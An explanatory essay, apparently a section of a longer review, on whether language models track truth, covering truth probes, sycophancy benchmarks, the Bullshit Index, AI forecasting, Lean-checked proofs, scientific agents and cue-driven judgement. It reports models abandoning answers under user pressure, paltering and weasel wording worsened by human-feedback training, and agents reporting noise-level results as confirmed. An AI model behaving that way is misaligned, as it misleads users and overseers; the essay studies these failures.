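Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the directions they found influence a model's output. They gave a model an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted its activity along the "true" direction. They measured how much this changed the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. They then repeated the test, shifting the activity in the opposite direction.

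The random ending is needed because a large enough shift will change the probability of almost any ending. Suppose the log-probability of "Latvia" is 0.9 higher after the shift towards "true" than after the opposite shift, and the log-probability of the random ending is 0.6 higher. Only the difference of 0.3 is specific to the correct answer. At the strongest setting, this specific effect averaged 0.44 standard deviations for Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe and 0.16 for the type of probe Marks and Tegmark introduced.

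The network appears to use these directions, but the figures leave out the sign of the effect, so they don't establish that a shift towards "true" always made the correct ending more likely. Another earlier probe scored 0.41 even though it transferred badly between subjects. A direction can therefore affect a model's answers without being a general representation of truth.

In conversation, what the user wants can also affect the answer. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) reviews earlier measurements of sycophancy. In SycEval, a 2025 test covering mathematics, science and common sense, leading models of the time changed their answers under pressure in 58% of cases. That figure includes changes from wrong to right, so changes from right to wrong were less frequent. ELEPHANT, another 2025 test, found that models giving advice protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points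 more often than people did.

Au and Noronha assembled 90 questions, 40 written by hand and 50 generated automatically, that use philosophical arguments to put pressure on a model. In one, the model first considers whether its commitment to avoiding harm is stable. It then reads that, according to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness, such a commitment is only a story constructed after the fact, and the user asks whether this changes its position. The results for seven open models were:

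| Model | Gave way at least partly | Gave way completely |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 86.7% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 68.9% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1% | 6.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning setting | 28.9% | 2.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 23.3% | 10.0% |

Most of the changes were partial, and some may have been reasonable. Only 20 of the 90 questions were factual, and a thoughtful person might qualify a claim about their own values after reading Dennett. GPT-4o did the marking, and in 78% of cases it agreed with a human marker on whether a model had given way. Two human markers agreed with each other in 70% of cases. The results show how easily some models shift their positions, but not how often they drop an answer that their own information supports.

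Au and Noronha then continued the conversation with four of the models and added a second philosophical argument. Mistral Small moved back towards its original position in 51% of cases and Llama in 47%. Nemotron, the steadiest model at first, did so in 12% and moved further away in 32%. So some models can return to an answer after an argument has moved them away from it.

### What human ratings do to honesty

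Landes describes a friend who likes people to think he is an insomniac and always claims to have slept less than he did. If he says he slept three hours, a listener who knows this habit can infer that he slept longer, because a consistent liar's statements depend on the truth. If the friend instead bullshits, picking a low number with no idea how long he slept, his answer doesn't depend on the truth and the listener learns nothing from it.

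*Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduced the Bullshit Index, which compares what a model asserts with its "internal belief", meaning the probability it gives to the claim when asked separately. The index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two.

For example, suppose a chatbot's probabilities favour "open" for 50 bridges and "closed" for another 50. If it always asserts the answer they favour, the correlation between its assertions and its probabilities is 1 and the index is 0. If it always asserts the opposite, the correlation is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar isn't indifferent. If it says that 40 bridges in each group are open, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

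*Machine Bullshit* also distinguishes four kinds of bullshit. A chatbot asked about a bridge that is down to one lane could produce any of them:

- **Empty rhetoric:** "This historic crossing connects communities."
- **Paltering**, which misleads with true statements: "The bridge is open", with no mention of the queue.
- **Weasel words:** "Many drivers may find it convenient."
- **Unverified claims:** "There's no traffic at the moment", without any traffic data.

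In tests on 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants and on two other datasets, training on human feedback made bullshit significantly worse. Prompting models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. Weasel words were the most common form of bullshit in political contexts.

Training on human ratings can therefore widen the gap between what a model's probabilities favour and what it asserts, even if the model doesn't become less well informed, since raters who don't know the answer can reward whatever pleases them. This is the strongest evidence for applying Frankfurt's term to finished chatbots. But the index only compares a model's answers in two settings, so it can't show whether the model's internal activity contained a truth signal, like the ones found by probes, when it made a false claim.

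### Is the signal missing or overridden?

A model that asserts something false about a familiar subject may have no stable representation of the truth, in which case nothing in its activity could have corrected the answer. Or it may have a partial representation that influenced the answer less than something else did, such as the user's apparent wishes.

The translation results favour the first explanation, as does the finding that probes failed to transfer from short lists of cities to longer ones. A representation of truth that changes with the language or the length of a list can't keep a model's answers honest in general. The transfer from sums to cities favours the second explanation, because it suggests that the network represents something that different kinds of true statement share. The cases where models returned to their original positions also favour the second explanation. Poulis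 and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Kevin Liu and others, which found cases where probes disagreed with a model's answers. When the model was uncertain, the probe's confidence was often the better guide to the truth.

One of Au and Noronha's remedies seems to support the second explanation further. They told the models to keep to well-reasoned positions and not to treat philosophical doubts as changes in the facts, and this was among the most effective instructions they tried. If a model gives its original answer again after such an instruction, it presumably still had the information. But the instruction might simply make the model stubborn. To rule that out, researchers would have to check that the model still changes its answer when the user is right.

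The two explanations differ most clearly over what happens inside a model when it gives in to a user. Suppose a model correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then switches to Sydney because the user insists. If other pressures overrode a truth signal, a good probe should still classify "Canberra is the capital" as true after the switch. If the model had no stable truth signal, the probe's reading should change along with the answer or become unreliable. Au and Noronha's main results concern answers, while Poulis and colleagues studied only internal activity, so neither study settles which explanation is right.

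Current evidence suggests that many networks represent something close to truth for short, familiar facts in ordinary English. If a network gets one of these facts wrong, something else may well have overridden that representation. But the network may have no usable signal to override when the wording is unusual or a question takes several steps to work out. "Indifferent to truth" is therefore too strong as a description of everything inside these networks, though it better fits some chatbots' assertions, particularly after training that rewarded them for pleasing people.

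## Can models find new truths and revise their answers on new evidence?

A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia may be recalling a sentence from its training text. The same doubt applies to most tests of language models, because the answers were on the web before training began. It doesn't apply to questions that nobody could answer at that point, such as what oil would cost a month later or how to prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A model that answers many of these correctly must be doing something other than recall.

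A model that gets a new answer right could still be doing something fairly simple. A forecaster who predicts "no change" every month will often be right, and a system that makes a million guesses will get some right by luck. Researchers therefore compare models with people, simple rules or market prices, and they need to count failures as well as successes.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o:

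Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose three forecasters answer three questions:

| Question | Outcome | Careful | Bold | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the bridge reopen this month? | Yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Will the price of petrol rise? | Yes | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Will the mayor resign? | No | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
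| **Brier score** | | **0.047** | **0.333** | **0.250** |

The careful forecaster's score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.047. The bold forecaster was right twice but did worse than the one who answered 50% every time, because confident mistakes carry a heavy penalty. Honest answers also have the lowest expected penalty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for answering 70% and 0.30 for answering 100%.

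Good calibration isn't enough. If the Mill Road bridge is shut on one evening in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of closure every evening is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, but never gives a useful warning. The live feed that missed two closures in 1,000 evenings would score 0.002.

### Models against human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates the rest from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that models can't have learned the answers in training because the outcomes aren't yet known. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*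 reported an earlier comparison in which the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better.

By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant gap in accuracy between superforecasters and the leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for this comparison, so if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a significant difference does not show that the systems match superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster forecast.

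Cassi's software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters the results and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the models, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It accepts that extrapolating from those forecasts becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers keep entering new systems, and quotes a respondent who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". That point is sound, though Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm and has an interest in the result.

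In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) also points out that entrants receive the market price with each market question. As of 11 August, 442 of the entrants with enough resolved questions had done worse than that price, and none had beaten it after a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored nearly everyone, so parity on these questions doesn't show that either the models or the superforecasters know anything the bettors don't.

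AI systems have also done well in open competition. On 5 September 2026, one won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, the first AI system to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast matters such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak beyond a ship's passengers. AI systems placed first, second and fifth, and people placed third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. His system beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them.

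Rankings in one cup don't show how wide the margins were. The cup covers only four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. In February, Metaculus (2026) still put its professional forecasters ahead of the models and projected that models would pass them by mid-2027. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, describes AI successes in such tournaments as more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

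Both ForecastBench and the cup use live questions. Tests on past events are easier to run, but they can leak the answer. A model asked in 2026 to "forecast" a 2025 election may find a page written after the vote. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system, AIA Forecaster, that narrowly beat the superforecaster median on past questions, scoring 0.108 against 0.111 (lower is better), with leaks affecting 1.65% of its search results. Its live trial covered only 64 markets, too few to tell whether it differed from the market consensus.

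Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the institute had found models significantly worse at conditional forecasting questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash.

Despite these reservations, the results are hard to explain as recall. A more plausible explanation that doesn't credit AI systems with better judgement is that they win by doing more research than people have time for. For one question, the start-up Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official PDF files. *Tetlock Among the Machines* accepts that models may have worse judgement than people but argues that judgement matters less in forecasting than its author used to think, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long.

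### Proofs of open problems

In mathematics, software can check a new answer with certainty. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and previously proved results.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. He included only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. It can use mathematical software and 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet. The models tested by late October had published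 training cutoffs no later than June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the problems.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI systems on the set of 68 conjectures. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model, solved two, for a score of 3%. By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 as solved by anyone, by any method. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release. Only solutions from Epoch AI's official test runs count towards a model's score.

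Solving a problem counts as discovery only if the problem was really open. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had retrieved solutions that mathematicians had already published, which was useful but was not discovery.

OpenAI's October 2026 release was much larger. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts that the model wrote. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. A family can include alternative proofs and consequences of one main result, so 722 is not the number of problems solved. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result.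 The work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function did not follow this procedure, and people edited that manuscript for readability.

The evidence for these results varies:

| Result | Who or what has checked it |
|---|---|
| A proof from Epoch AI's own test runs | Lean, against a statement fixed in advance |
| An OpenAI manuscript with a Lean version | Lean, for the formal statement that OpenAI supplied |
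| An OpenAI manuscript without a Lean version | No independent checker at the time of release |

OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted said the batch included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but didn't endorse the findings. Other mathematicians had not confirmed the most prominent claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science.

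A Lean proof can also be valid but prove the wrong thing. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote it in Lean but left out "greater than 2", a model could disprove the statement by pointing to the number 2. Lean would accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. To prevent this, Epoch AI took 50 of its statements from a public library and had Bloom review the ones that Epoch AI's own software had translated into Lean. Its checker confirms that a submission proves the exact statement posed.

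### Model, search or checker?

Suppose the proof checker Lean accepts a proof on a language model's fortieth attempt. Lean couldn't have found the proof alone, because a proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, too many for any computer to try. The model has to propose steps good enough for the search to succeed. Lean distinguishes the valid attempt from the 39 faulty ones, and its error messages help the model repair bad steps. The combined system can therefore detect and correct errors in a way the model can't without Lean.

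Epoch AI gives every model the same budget, tools and checker, so differences in their scores mostly reflect the models. It is harder to tell how much credit the model deserves for OpenAI's results, because OpenAI chose the problems and, according to International Business Times Australia, didn't publish its prompts. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't revealed how many other problems it had tried without success. The October release does include the number attempted.

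Some of the ability seems to belong to the models themselves. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a claim that two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, later proved one of the August results in ordinary chat, without special software. Their users had an advantage because they already knew the problem was solvable.

At least where Lean has checked the right statement, a system built around a language model has found a truth that nobody had recorded. The finished proofs weren't in the training text, and Lean's check doesn't depend on what anyone had written about the problem. This holds even if the models only recombined techniques from published proofs, as they may well have done in many of the manuscripts and as people do in many of their own proofs.

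### What agents do with evidence

Models have a poor record of revising a hypothesis when an experiment contradicts it. Chemists have to do this, whereas mathematicians can prove a theorem without making new observations.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined more than 25,000 runs of AI agents, which are models that use tools in a loop until they finish a task. The runs covered eight domains. In four, including molecular simulation, the agents mainly had to carry out a known procedure. In three others, they had to form and test hypotheses, for example by adding reagents to a simulated solution to find out which ions it contained. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell between these two types. The models were the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and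 the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of transcripts as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and mark which steps depended on which. The sample had 619 transcripts, according to *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* in Science News. Some of the work Claude labelled was its own. On 25 transcripts that people also labelled, Claude agreed with them 95.7% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 92.6% of the time.

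| Pattern | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Ignored evidence at least once | 68% |
| Made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In one run, Claude had to identify a compound from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester, simulated the spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real sample showed three. It wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester," but then gave the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations can contain errors.

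The 68% is the share of transcripts in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence ignored. The 26% is also a share of all transcripts, not of the occasions on which evidence refuted a hypothesis. The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how much worse the agents were than chemists, who can also be slow to abandon a favourite idea. The agents ignored evidence more often in the procedural domains (82%) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%), yet they scored best in the procedural domains, so some of the evidence they ignored can't have mattered much.

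Ríos-García and colleagues also analysed what predicted success. They measured each model's knowledge and reasoning ability with separate questions and fitted a statistical model to the results. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%. The scaffold, meaning the software that prompts the model and runs its tools, accounted for 1.5%. Giving agents the first steps of an earlier successful run didn't help in the harder domains unless those steps made up nearly the whole solution. They conclude that better scaffolds can't fix the agents' reasoning and that developers will have to improve it through training.

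The 1.5% figure doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The study compared three very different models but only two simple scaffolds, and a factor that hardly varies can't explain much variance. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that a more demanding scaffold did change an agent's behaviour. With ordinary planning software, the agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With a protocol that tied each belief to recorded evidence, it reversed some of its initial beliefs in every task. This shows that the scaffold can matter, though not that the revised beliefs were correct.

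*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this more directly by changing the data and checking whether the answer changed. When the researchers withdrew the data behind the correct answer, agents reported in only 35% of runs that the remaining data couldn't settle the question. In 84% of those runs, they gave the original answer anyway. When the researchers reversed the data, agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict, so they gave no sign of the distrust a scientist might reasonably have for data that contradict established biology. One of the agents used Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem isn't confined to 2025 models.

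Agents also make the opposite mistake of reading too much into weak evidence. *Agon* (2026), a paper by the builders of a research system, describes how the system reported hypotheses as confirmed when the results were indistinguishable from noise. In one case, it reported that a robot-control program was learning because an error measure had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, though the program had never completed its task.

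### Why models guess

An agent that notices the data are missing and still answers is behaving like a student in an exam with no penalty for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers encourage this guessing by optimising models for tests that mark "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it should get about ten more right. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives it as 2, but its formula gives 3).

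| Marking scheme | Guesses on the other 40 | Answers "I don't know" to them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 70 | 60 |
| 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one, 0 for "I don't know" | −20 | 60 |

Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Letting models search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn credit whenever the search fails.

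Many of the wrong guesses come from pretraining. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that saw it once, or never, can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also explain why guessing raises test scores, but they don't measure how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from the way developers test them.

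The guesses are hard to spot. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2% of the time, so a hedge is some evidence of error, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would often be misled. Forecasting systems, by contrast, have to state a probability, and the Brier score favours an honest one, so their developers have a reason to correct overconfidence.

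### New truths from unreliable reasoning

A system that handles evidence badly can still find new truths if something else catches its mistakes. Suppose an agent fails in 95% of its attempts at a proof. With 100 independent attempts and the proof checker Lean to check them, it has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one valid proof. A chemistry agent with the same error rate, one attempt and no checker would be right 5% of the time. Only the experimental evidence could correct it, and the agent may ignore that evidence. In the two hardest chemistry domains that Ríos-García and colleagues studied, the chance that four to six attempts would all succeed was below 5%.

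Forecasters can't check their answers before the event, but they can combine several models, which cancels some of the individual errors. Forecasting software can also start from scratch each day with the latest news. It then never has to abandon a hypothesis it has already committed to, something the laboratory agents often failed to do.

Some of the contrast comes from comparing different generations of models. GPT-4o is about two years older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may revise their hypotheses more readily. But agents also kept their answers after researchers reversed the data, in runs from the same autumn as OpenAI's manuscripts. A scientific question often resembles one that researchers have already answered, so a model may repeat the familiar answer even when new data support a different one, whereas an open conjecture has no established answer to repeat.

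## Do models weigh reasons, or respond to surface cues?

The laboratory agent that ruled out a compound and then gave that compound as its answer had stated a reason but given it no weight. Failure is harder to spot when a system reaches the same verdict as a good judge, but only because certain words usually go with that verdict. Whether such a system judges depends partly on what judging requires, and philosophers disagree widely about that.

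### Three accounts of judgement

Immanuel Kant defined judgement as "the capacity to subsume under rules" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*). Subsuming a case under a rule means recognising that the rule applies to it. Suppose a highways manual tells officers to close a bridge when the surface is dangerous, and an officer finds a patch of ice by the kerb. The manual could add that ice more than a metre wide is dangerous, but the officer would still have to decide whether frozen slush counts as ice. Someone has to apply each new rule, so at some point they must do so without another rule to guide them. Kant argues similarly in the *Critique of Judgement* that an objective rule for judgement would need a further faculty of judgement to apply it.

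Kant's argument counts against the idea that a long enough manual of rules could replace judgement. Many early AI programs were manuals of this kind. Neural networks learn mostly from examples, which Kant thought sharpen judgement, so his argument doesn't rule them out. On his account, the main test of a model is whether it sorts new and awkward cases correctly.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, from judgement, which he describes as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Someone who exercises judgement in this sense must care about the world and have something at stake in getting it right. An officer who leaves an icy bridge open may have to live with a driver's death, while a chatbot that advised leaving it open would lose nothing. Before ChatGPT appeared, Smith argued that nothing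 in AI as then conceived came close to judgement.

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that this conception is highly idealised. She accepts that it may be an appropriate standard for intelligence, but thinks it gives less guidance than Smith supposes about when to use AI. A bored official stamping parking permits probably also falls short of that standard, and a town might still reasonably prefer either the official or a machine for the job.

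Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom tie judgement to the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Brandom contrasts a person who reports "That's red" with a parrot trained to make the same sound whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as accurate, but the person's claim also commits them to the thing being coloured and not green. If someone points out that a red lamp is lighting it, the person has to defend the claim or withdraw it. Sambrotta (2025), cited in Chacón Sartori's *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), applies this view to language models. He argues that they follow statistical patterns instead of norms of inference, so they can appear to reason without entering what Sellars called the "logical space of reasons".

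Experiments can test part of what Sellars and Brandom's account seems to require. Testers can check whether a model that answers "The bridge is open" also accepts that a driver can cross it, and whether it withdraws the answer when the driver reports a barrier. But the account also seems to require that the model have standing as someone whom others can hold to their word, and a model could pass every such test without having that standing.

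### Rating the news

In the best-known experiment on models' judgement, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*) gave six models the text of home pages from 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They didn't define "reliable", so the models had to apply the concept without a rule. The researchers compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets for accuracy, editorial standards and transparency. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

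The models flagged between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did less well on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick called 35% of them unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32%. On 916 sites that another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, had also assessed, the models were often over 90% accurate when credibility was clearly high or low. They disagreed most about sites of medium credibility, where Kant's kind of judgement matters most. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick classed about three-quarters of these sites as unreliable.

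Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training text, so a model may confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that share some of its vocabulary. They don't attribute the errors to partisan preference.

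Each model also gave keywords to explain its rating. For reliable sites, these concerned neutrality, transparency and, for some models, "local news". For unreliable sites, they included "conspiracy", "deep state" and the names of politicians such as Trump and Biden. Keywords that summarised a site's content overlapped much more between reliable and unreliable sites, which suggests that the sites covered similar topics in different ways.

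In another test, the models received only a site's web address. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, penalize both false alarms and misses. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the page, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models therefore achieved most of their performance without the page.

Finally, Loru and colleagues had 50 people untrained in fact-checking follow the same procedure as software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at an Italian news site and up to two of its articles, scored the site on each criterion and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites both groups assessed, the agents flagged every site that NewsGuard rated unreliable but struggled with the reliable ones. The people's verdicts bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that people rated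 reliable.

Agents and people both generally ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about a site's ownership, which professional fact-checkers also look for, while people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are older than today's leading models, and none was built to write out long reasoning before answering. The error rates may therefore be a poor guide to how current models perform, though the problem of interpreting the results remains.

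### Does using cues rule out judgement?

Loru and colleagues write that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors" instead of reasoning from context. Publicity for the study was less careful. Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* states flatly that models are based on lexical associations. Walter Quattrociocchi, the study's senior researcher, wrote "Where a human judges, a model correlates" in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*.

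The keywords can't support such a strong claim, because they are also outputs of the model. A model that rejected a site for its record of false stories might list "deep state" as a keyword because the phrase appears on the page. Another might reject the site because of that phrase but list "lack of transparency", since people often use those words to explain such ratings. To find out how the phrase affected the verdict, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the verdict changed.

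People's reports about themselves have the same weakness. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned position.

A statistical cue can also be a reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that "deep state" appears on 80% of unreliable home pages and 10% of reliable ones, and that the two kinds of site are equally common. A page with the phrase then has an 89% chance of being unreliable, so the phrase is a good reason for suspicion. Now suppose the page also links to a corrections policy, found on 60% of reliable sites and 5% of unreliable ones. If the two cues are unrelated within each kind of site, the chance that the site is unreliable falls to 40%. Anyone who changes their verdict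 accordingly has weighed one piece of evidence against another, using only correlations. A doctor does something similar when a patient with a rash turns out to have switched soaps.

It would count against judgement if a cue kept influencing a model after something else on the page had cancelled it. For example, a newspaper might use the phrase "deep state" in an article debunking the theory. The rejected right-leaning outlets are the study's best evidence of such a failure, because the usual association led to mistakes there. But some of their home pages may have contained too little information to correct the first impression.

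Relying on the web address can also be sensible. Readers who know a newspaper's record have a good reason to trust or distrust it before they read it, and professional fact-checkers often leave a site to find out what others think of it. But reputations can go out of date. If a new owner sacks the reporters and fills the site with rumours, a verdict based on the address will stay the same.

The human results give even less support to the idea that people judge while models correlate. People agreed with the experts less than the agents did and gave more weight to style. Loru and colleagues took it as a likely sign of deliberation when people ranked factual accuracy first, but attributed the same ranking by the agents to learned patterns. The ranking itself can't justify treating the two differently, and the participants recorded rankings, scores and verdicts, which don't show what they were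 thinking.

### The claim or the citation?

A better way to test a cue's effect is to vary it while keeping the facts fixed. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) did this with citations. Its June 2026 benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts with claims about science, medicine, law and general knowledge. Half the claims are true and half false, and each appears with a real or an invented citation. A separate set of prompts has no citation. If a model judges claims on their merits, adding a citation should make little difference to its answers about facts it has already learned.

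The benchmark tested seven models, using another model to mark their answers against the known truth. These were their error rates:

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, invented citation | False claim, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% |
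| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% |

Every model made more mistakes about true claims when they came with an invented citation. In Khurana and colleagues' figures, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek made even more mistakes on false claims with no citation, which contradicts the paper's statement that true claims with invented citations were the worst combination for every model.

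When claims came with an invented citation, Claude, Llama and GPT 5.4 mini rejected more of them, both true and false. Claude's error rate rose by 15 points on true claims and fell by 6.5 points, to about 10.5%, on false ones, and it was no better at telling them apart. Khurana and colleagues describe the effect as reasoning under "authority pressure", but if these models had deferred to authority, they should have accepted more claims, making fewer mistakes on true claims and more on false ones. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini tended to make more mistakes on both kinds.

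In AuthorityBench, even real citations raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points. Some of the benchmark's references don't match their claims, and a person might reasonably doubt a statement about a film that cited a medical journal. But the citation's position in the sentence mattered more than the journal's prestige or the region suggested by the author's surname, which made almost no difference. Opening with "According to" and the source was among the riskiest formats for most models, while giving only a name and a year was usually the safest. Position is a surface cue, because it has no bearing on whether a claim is true.

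The answers still depended heavily on whether the claims were true, especially for DeepSeek. But most of the models are small or inexpensive, and Khurana and colleagues didn't test people, who may be put off just as easily by an odd reference.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models to evaluate 4,800 short texts on 24 topics, and varied who each text was attributed to. The models agreed less with a text when the prompt attributed it to a Chinese person. Two of the four, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, write out their reasoning before answering, which isn't enough to remove the bias.

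### Is the stated reasoning what produced the answer?

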